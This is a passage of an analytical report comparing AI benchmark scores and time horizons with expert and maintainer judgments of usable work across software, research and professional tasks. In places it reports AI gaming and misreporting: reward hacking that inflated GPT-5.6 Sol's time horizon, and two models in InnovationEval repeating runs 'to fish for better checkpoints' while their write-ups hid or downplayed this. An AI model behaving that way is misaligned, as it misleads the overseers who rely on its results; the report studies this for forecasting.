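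Apart from failures in core function, defects were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. This suggests that a model can get better at making code work without getting better at documenting it, which would be evidence against transfer. But with only four passing patches, each one counts for 25 percentage points in the table. The small sample also makes the headline result fragile. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of these four were. The reviewers also didn't maintain these libraries, and both libraries have stricter standards than most software.

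### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used more patches and better judges. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed.

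METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. That problem seems to have been rare here. Maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found a good patch for only one issue.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion or taste. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

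On average, about 57% of the models' attempts passed the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 22%, or 32% after the adjustment. The gap was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests and satisfied maintainers much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. Maintainers would merge only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas the previous model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. Progress on the unmeasured part of the job seems to have come a little after progress on the measured part, but this is a sequence of only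 four models from one company.

### From pass rates to a lag

The time-horizon formula can convert the two pass rates into a lag. If *p* is the share of attempts that pass the tests and *q* is the share that maintainers would merge, the test-based horizon is longer by

doublings = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / β

With *p* = 0.57, the first logarithm is 0.28. With *q* = 0.32, the second is −0.75. The difference is about 1.04, and dividing by β = 0.6 gives 1.7 doublings. The horizon measured by tests is therefore about 3.3 times as long as the one measured by maintainers. That is a lag of 7 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 12 months if it doubles every seven. Using the unadjusted merge rate of 22% gives 2.6 doublings, which is a sixfold difference and a lag of 10 or 18 months.

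METR also fitted horizons directly, using estimates of how long each issue would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

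These ratios are rough. Most issues in the benchmark take a person similar amounts of time, so the fitted curves extend beyond the data, and rounding a horizon to 2 minutes can change the ratio a lot. Still, the typical ratio is close to the sixfold difference that the formula gives.

The last three rows show that test scores can mislead when used to compare models of similar age. Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, but their horizons differed by a factor of four when judged by maintainers. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

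### Is the gap growing?

The evidence so far is too weak to tell whether the gap is constant or growing. If it is constant, forecasters could read the test score and add a fixed delay. If it is growing, test scores will increasingly overstate how much usable work models can do.

METR found that the adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. The result also depends on which data are included. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened in two of the three projects and appeared to narrow in the third, scikit-learn.

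Percentage points are also a poor way to measure this gap, because it grows as more patches pass the tests, even if the passing patches are no worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 56% of the patches that pass, which is roughly the adjusted average. If 30% of attempts pass, the gap is 13 points. If 70% pass, it is 31 points. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year, so a constant acceptance rate would have widened the gap by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. The widening is therefore not evidence that passing patches were getting worse. But a constant acceptance rate would eventually produce a growing lag, because the merge rate could never exceed 56% of the human level, even if every patch passed.

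Time horizons avoid this problem but are even less certain. METR estimates that the horizon took 9.8 months longer to double when measured by maintainers' judgment than when measured by tests. The 95% interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out one model at a time and predicted its merge rate from the others. A flat line had a typical error of 10 percentage points, compared with 11 for METR's rising line. Five models can't support the post's conclusion. With so few points, a flat line often predicts best even if the true trend is upward, because it has no slope to get wrong.

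None of these models is recent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a newer benchmark that tries to build the maintainers' judgment into the score. It comes from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria, and a patch gets zero if it fails any criterion they would consider a reason not to merge. Programs check some criteria and an AI judge checks others, such as readability. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

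Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standards and used larger tasks. Eight models that had scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version scored between 18% and 46% on this one. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, lost 9 points, while Kimi K3 lost 27. If better models lose less when standards rise, the gap between working code and usable code should shrink over time. But the new tasks required 89% more lines of code on average, so the weaker models may have struggled with the size of the tasks rather than the higher standards.

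In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), nine coding agents built games from written designs. About 94% of the games compiled and ran, whether the design was small or large, but the average score for faithfulness to the design fell from 71 on small designs to 51 on large ones. A test that checked only whether the games ran would have missed this drop. So the gap may grow as people give models bigger jobs, even if it stays constant for jobs of a fixed size.

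Reward hacking can make the two grades diverge much further. According to eWeek (2026), a technology news site, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted runs in which it cheated as failures, and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. The higher figure is more than 23 times the lower one, but it is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Since some models cheat more than others, the gap could jump from one release to the next without following a trend.

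### Evidence from everyday use

If higher test scores led promptly to more usable work, developers who switched to a higher-scoring model should get more patches merged. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested this using an export ban that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used it, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of patches merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

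Merge rates also stayed flat after five ordinary model upgrades, but this was a weak test of quality. Developers were already getting about 95% of their patches merged before upgrading, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 patches from the Fable 5 comparison, patch authors had merged 95% of the patches themselves. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that the author was satisfied, whereas METR's maintainers were judging other people's work.

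The number of patches merged per week had more room to rise. After the upgrades, it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A large immediate jump in output is therefore unlikely, but better models might have made the patches more valuable without increasing their number.

Timing developers directly would avoid some of these problems. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, and time spent cleaning up AI code may be part of the reason. METR started a second trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its data as unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial likely understates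 the benefit.

### Rejected human patches and the chance to revise

Maintainers reject human work too, and human contributors can normally revise it. The models METR tested had one attempt each and no feedback. How much of the gap does this explain?

Adjusting for rejected human patches reduces the gap from 35 points to 24, but it can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Maintainers would have had to reject about 61% of the human patches to close it, and they rejected 32%. Because there were only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 17 and 30 points. The comparison may also be unfair to the models, because the human patches had already been reviewed and revised before the projects first merged them. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for AI patches.

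No one has measured how much revision would help, but the maintainers in METR's study also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, which gives some indication. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 35 points to 24. About 85% of human patches meet this lower standard, and adjusting for that leaves a gap of about 18 points. So differences of opinion and small unfinished details together explain roughly half of the original gap. The remaining patches needed more substantial work. A model might be able to do this after reading a maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the gap isn't evidence of a fixed limit on ability.

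Written guidelines alone don't seem to be enough. FrontierCode gives models each project's rules for testing and style, and the models still fail. In one task, the model had to send every warning message in a program through a single new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place. A maintainer would notice this and could explain it in one sentence, but the models never received that kind of help.

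The need for feedback still matters to a forecaster. A model that produces usable code after two rounds of comments saves a maintainer less time than one that gets it right the first time, but the two can have the same test score.

### How far the results apply outside software

All of these comparisons come from software, where tests already cover the most important part of the job. The estimated lag between code that passes its tests and usable code is 7 to 18 months. Legal advice has no equivalent tests, so researchers can't measure the same gap there, and any checker may miss a larger share of what makes the work good.

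FrontierCode also shows that people can turn some of this judgment into a score, but its developers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. They could also draw on years of recorded decisions about which patches to merge, and many professions keep no comparable public record.

Like the professional benchmarks, these tasks began with a problem that someone had already described. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, says that much of the difficulty in real work is figuring out what to do.

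## Open-ended tasks judged by experts across successive models

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR tested models on tasks where the hard part is deciding what would be useful, and its staff graded some of the results. METR also extended its software tests, so readers can compare progress on both kinds of work.

METR added software tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures agree with METR's earlier ones. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 4.1 doublings, or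 about 15 months at that rate, which leads to November 2026.

The level is less certain than the pace because it depends on how long people take. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's original method averages only the successful human attempts. Counting failed attempts too raises models' horizons by 28–47%, so software would have reached any given level one to two months earlier. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, that would matter more because it could change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

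### Designing evaluations

One judgment task was designing new evaluations, and METR staff found none of the models' work on it useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Faisal's article, by contrast, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

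Neither article explains where the bar is. METR most likely graded the designs on a scale where a design can pass without being one that a researcher would want to run. Faisal may have taken "the bar" to mean usefulness, or counted a borderline pass as a failure.

If this reading is right, models improved at evaluation design over the year, which counts against the strictest domain-specific explanation. But we can't tell from the grades whether models improved as fast at evaluation design as they did at software. The software horizon doubled every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold in that year, and we can't convert a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into a number of doublings.

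### Progress that pass-or-fail grading hides

A small test of 12 models shows how years of improvement can go unnoticed when people ask only whether the work is good enough. A researcher asked each model, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two players, one of them truthful, argue about which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

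The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before GPT-5. On a pass-or-fail measure, the ability seems to have arrived all at once, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. GPT-3.5 could set up the digit classifier but not train it properly. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a genuine debate, in one of its three attempts. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts substantially reproduced the experiment.

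Simple arithmetic explains the sudden jump. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

P(complete success) = q^14

At *q* = 0.6, fewer than 0.1% of attempts succeed, compared with 4% at 0.8 and 49% at 0.95. An evaluator who recorded only complete successes would see almost no improvement as *q* rose from 0.6 to 0.8, then an apparent breakthrough as it rose to 0.95.

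The researcher also argues that in 2023 this task would have looked impossible to check automatically, because every attempt was too far from correct for a checker to tell better from worse. Once models produced partial solutions, the same list of requirements was enough to rank them. Some work may therefore seem unmeasurable partly because models are still bad at it.

This is useful evidence about grading but weaker evidence about open-ended ability. Most of the job was programming, and the researcher could list the requirements because somebody had already done the experiment. No such list exists for choosing a research question. Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability, because an attempt can meet most of the requirements and still be worthless as an experiment. For example, some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but left out a minus sign, so the player who was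 supposed to lie helped the honest one instead.

The arithmetic suggests that useful designs could appear fairly abruptly among METR's evaluation designs if a good design depends on getting many things right at once. The count of useful designs is still zero, so a forecaster who tracked only that count would get no warning.

### Rating philosophical arguments

METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans. The task was probably *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), a dataset METR had used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR (2026)) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)). According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the reason for building such tests is that models are typically worse at questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, and much AI safety work involves such questions.

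LMCA avoids the need for agreed answers by asking about the quality of arguments. Experts can judge that a particular objection to a decision theory is weak, even if people never agree on which theory is right. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates the arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and experts' ratings.

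There are only 2,140 expert ratings, so at least 782 of the arguments, over half, have a single rating. Disagreement between experts then limits how high any score can go. If two experts' ratings correlate at *r*, and their errors are independent, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with one expert's at

maximum score = √r

With *r* = 0.5, for instance, a perfect judge would score 0.71 and a second expert would score 0.50. A model could beat human experts on such a test and still have a lot of room to improve. Models that score below the experts have further to go than the raw difference suggests.

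Models may be able to catch up quickly here if developers train them on expert ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that gave very high scores (0.9 or more) to 29% of the AI-written objections that an expert considered extremely weak, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the AI-written ones such a score. It may have learned only to distrust fluent, confident prose, which would help it much less with a bad argument in plain language. The way the dataset was built could also explain part of the result.

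### One model to the next

METR's reviews of individual models contain a similar contrast. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was information from Anthropic and the model's performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. This assessment compares the two models on verifiable tasks, but it doesn't show how much Mythos 5.2 improved at AI research and development as a whole, because a model could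 fall short of full automation whether it had improved a great deal or not at all.

### Inventing a training method

Some research tasks are open-ended but produce a result that a program can score. Epoch AI built a test of this kind, called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

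On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that came from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. The best of ten identical runs will on average beat their mean by about 1.5 standard deviations, so even a useless method can appear to work. The models' reasoning showed that they recognised this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A program had produced the scores,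 but people had to read the run records to interpret them.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which gave them an unfair advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, so some of the difficulty must be in carrying out an idea rather than having one. The test covers only one invention, and the results can't show how fast this ability is improving because the later models were familiar with that invention.

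The result also complicates the idea that AI improves at measurable tasks first. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in a survey of such experiments that AI agents have beaten a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. That task also has a numerical score. Agents probably do better on it because they can try many small changes and quickly see which ones help, while a new training method may show no benefit until several parts work together.

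### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

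They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Twelve of the study's coauthors had predicted the outcome before seeing any results. One skipped the open-ended question about how the agents might fail, so some counts are out of 11.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A weak accept or better | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Minor findings that interest the original authors | 60% chance (median) | Yes |
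| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected them | No evidence of it |

The coauthors were right to doubt the agents' research judgment, but badly underestimated how good the agents were at engineering. The agents repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for a few things, such as a bug in the surrounding software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing.

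Two rejections alone are weak evidence of a lag. Extrapolating back from 40 hours in November 2026 puts the best software horizon in early July at about 17 hours. If a question took the original authors 160 hours, the horizon formula with β = 0.6 gives a 13% chance of success on a software task of that length. Both attempts would then fail about three times in four, even if models were as good at research as at software.

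How the agents failed is more informative. The agent studying personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for did not exist. One of the original authors called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent left more than half of its budget for the model unspent, so a shortage of time or money probably doesn't explain the failures.

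The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research before AI agents can produce good research, developers could use the reviewers' scores as a reward in training, and the gap might close quickly. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

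The software around the model could also have caused some of the failures. A bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in software made by OpenAI. The agent failed in most of the same ways, but it did find a real dataset to work with, and it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving money unused.

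The study is what its authors call an *open-world evaluation*, in which people closely examine a few long, realistic attempts instead of scoring many short ones. In an earlier one, by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent using the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and published an iPhone app without help. An app has to work and meet the app store's rules, but a research paper also has to contribute something worth knowing. The newer model failed at the research task, which suggests that the ability to build apps arrives before the ability to do research. However, the comparison is only anecdotal because it covers one app and two papers.

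### Paid work

Most professional work is less open-ended than research, and two collections of tasks have measured how well models do it. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations with tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, and GPT-5's 38.8% of the time. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Models can evidently improve fast at expert-judged work, at least when someone supplies the instructions and files.

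The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, produced very different results. Its 240 projects came from freelancers in fields such as design, architecture and video, and half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

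Project length explains only a little of this difference. If all tasks within each collection are treated as equally long, the horizon formula with β = 0.6 gives a horizon of about 6 hours for the GDPval result and about 10 minutes for the Remote Labor Index result. The first is nearly three times GPT-5's software horizon, and the second is less than a tenth of it.

A more important difference is what the judges are asked to decide. On GDPval, a model gets credit if its work ties with or beats that of one professional, whose own work may have faults. On the Remote Labor Index, the whole delivery has to be acceptable, so one corrupted video file can make an otherwise good project fail. Many of the Index's projects also need skills with images, sound or three-dimensional models. Current training may neglect these skills for reasons unrelated to how easily people can judge the results.

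Recent tests still find that models fall short on complete jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. A forecaster who relied on that index would know which models were strongest but not whether any of them met that standard.

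### How far behind software?

These results allow rough estimates of lag. The best software horizon was about 5 hours in January 2026 and 12 hours a few weeks later, so it passed GDPval's 6 hours early that year. For the Remote Labor Index, the software horizon would have been 10 minutes in about April 2024, counting back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 at four months per doubling.

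The comparison for research is software projects that take people weeks or months. Cotra notes that in February 2026 agents were already completing some very well-specified projects of that size, such as a web browser or a C compiler, though imperfectly.

| Open-ended work | Level reached | Comparable level in software | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About half of comparisons won or tied, September 2025 | Early 2026 | About −4 months |
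| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% of projects acceptable, October 2025 | About April 2024 | About 18 months |
| Answering a given research question | Not reached by mid-2026 | February 2026, on selected projects | At least 4 months |
| Designing evaluations | "Borderline above the bar", November 2026 | No human time to compare | Unknown |

The negative figure for GDPval means that models reached the six-hour level there before they did in software. This does not show that office work is easier for AI than programming, because METR's software tasks require a working result and GDPval requires only a favourable comparison. The 18-month figure comes from a standard closer to METR's, so it is probably the better guide to when models can deliver finished work. However, it is sensitive to its assumptions. It would be about 26 months at seven months per doubling, and a 2.5% success rate is so far from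 50% that the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed value of β.

The research estimate is only a lower limit, and it is based on the software projects that best suited AI. Judging by the more typical tasks in METR's set, models were not expected to manage projects of that length in either field by mid-2026, as the calculation for the two rejected papers showed. If models start to produce acceptable papers in 2027, the lag will have been about a year or a little more, but these studies don't rule out a much longer lag.

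### Limits of expert grading

With two papers and no acceptances, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.22² is about 0.05). With 20 papers and no acceptances, the upper limit would be 14%. But it is hard to repeat a review that takes an expert days 20 times for every new model, and developers would have released another model before the reviews were finished. The earlier detection-delay calculation assumed 50 judged tasks, far more than most of these studies of research ability had.

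Experts also disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. Because the conference rejects most submissions, this meant that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. GDPval's experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons. If the experts are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and each comparison has only two possible outcomes, an individual expert is right about 82% of the time.

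High agreement between judges is not always reassuring, because judges without any skill can agree most of the time when nearly all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would reach the same decision on 95% of them.

The original authors may have favoured their own approach over the agent's, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's designers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published most of the reviews and records so that others could check their interpretation. Hiding a paper's origin would remove one source of bias, but the people best able to judge an answer to a new question are usually those who have already tried to answer it.

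Graders' standards can also change between one model and the next. Researchers who work with better AI tools every few months may come to see last year's impressive design as routine, and so understate progress. Or they may grow used to a model's habits and stop noticing its faults. The safest way to measure a year's improvement is to save the old models' work and have the same people grade it again, unlabeled and mixed with the new work. This at least doubles the amount of grading, but without it a forecaster can't tell how much of the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" came from the models rather than the graders. Matt Putz, a researcher on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

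## Records of AI use inside companies

Experts can grade only a few long projects for each new model. AI companies have far more evidence about real work, because their researchers hand tasks to AI agents all day and the software logs them. But nobody chose those tasks to measure ability, and the companies decide which figures to publish.

### How OpenAI grades delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company judges the tasks its researchers delegate. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would take, and counts how often someone had to step in. Its charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In the post, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

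Leaving out uncertain outcomes biases a record of real work toward tasks that are easy to measure. A repair to a training run usually works or fails within hours, but a plan for next month's experiments may have no clear outcome when the classifier assesses it, so the record probably omits it. Suppose agents succeed at 46% of tasks with clear outcomes and 20% of the others, and the others make up 40% of all tasks. The true success rate would be 36%, ten points below the published rate.

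OpenAI published a second post with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished without intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures are not a direct continuation of the September series.

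Finishing without intervention is a strict standard. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the success rate including those tasks was more than twice the rate without them. Some interventions may also reflect a researcher's change of mind rather than an agent's mistake. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" when its agents still failed to finish most half-day tasks alone. The term means a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

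Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Code is fairly easy to test, so ease of checking can't fully explain the gap. Monitoring mostly requires noticing that something is wrong, while new code for running models has to be fast and fit into a large existing system.

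According to OpenAI, high-level planning, the most open-ended work, was still a minimal share of agents' output in August. That share is a weak measure, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program, and researchers may prefer to make planning decisions themselves even when an agent could help.

The November interviews are more informative. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If these accounts are right, agents began contributing to an open-ended part of research in the time between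 the two models, though a few interviews can't show how much.

### From success rates to a doubling time

The time-horizon formula can convert the rise from 23% to 46% into doublings of the time horizon. The log-odds of success rose by 1.05, from ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21 to ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16. With β = 0.6, the average on METR's tasks, that is about 1.7 doublings in the seven months from March to October, or about one every four months. The same calculation for the longer tasks gives 2.1 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The reported pace on METR's software tests, one doubling every 3.6 months, lies between the two.

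This is only an illustration, because OpenAI estimated the human times instead of timing people, and nobody has shown that β = 0.6 suits its researchers' tasks. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could alter the result considerably.

For example, suppose agents did only the two kinds of work above, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 10% to 25% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise by 8 points without any improvement in the agents. Subtracting those 8 points from October's figure leaves 38%, which implies a doubling time of about six months. Researchers could also have delegated harder tasks over time. If October's agents would have finished 54% of the tasks delegated in March, the horizon doubled about every three months.

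There is evidence for a shift in each direction. The September post lists monitoring among the kinds of agent work that had grown notably since January, but it also describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Some of the change was unrelated to agents' capabilities. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

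### Benchmark horizons and internal horizons

Naam argues from internal data of this kind that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. He compares estimates of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI's model, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times the company's internal figure. For Google's model, it was 41 times the internal figure, which comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The same ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid progress, were 111 and 114.

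Naam also compared the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Both are far shorter than a week of autonomous work.

Naam inferred the benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons, which METR did not measure directly. They can be checked against the best models' reported 50% horizon in November, about 40 hours. An 80% horizon is typically about a fifth as long, or 8 hours here, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 53 times Google's 9 minutes. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps therefore look about right, but the 26.7-hour estimate seems about three times too long.

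Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models do at work. This matters much more for the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, than for 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with an estimate for its own model. Naam responds to the lack of Anthropic data by noting that the company has not published anything as detailed as OpenAI has, and calls on it to do so.

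A third objection, which Naam also discusses in an addendum, is that some of the tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks can't be done, for example because a researcher asks an agent to fix a bug in someone else's system. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, agents would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With β = 0.6, the horizon at 94% is a fifth of the horizon at 80%, so the gap of 33 would shrink to about 7. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. A share of 15% is plausible, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks in OSWorld, even though its designers had prepared them in advance.

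The objection is much weaker at 50% success, where the same share of impossible tasks would shorten the measured horizon by only about a third. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent, but it makes the comparison very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length.

The internal horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer software tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If delegated work is similar, agents would need to improve only a little to go from 12 minutes to 30. That would reduce the gap to the benchmark estimate of about 6.6 hours from a factor of 33 to a factor of 13.

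Naam's broader explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them. The paired grading of software patches showed the same bias, which would leave a gap even after all these corrections.

### Is the internal gap growing?

Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. The success rates for March and October allow a rough test. Two groups of tasks are enough to estimate both the slope β and the horizon with the formula. The table treats each task's length as the geometric mean of the endpoints of its group's range, which is 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

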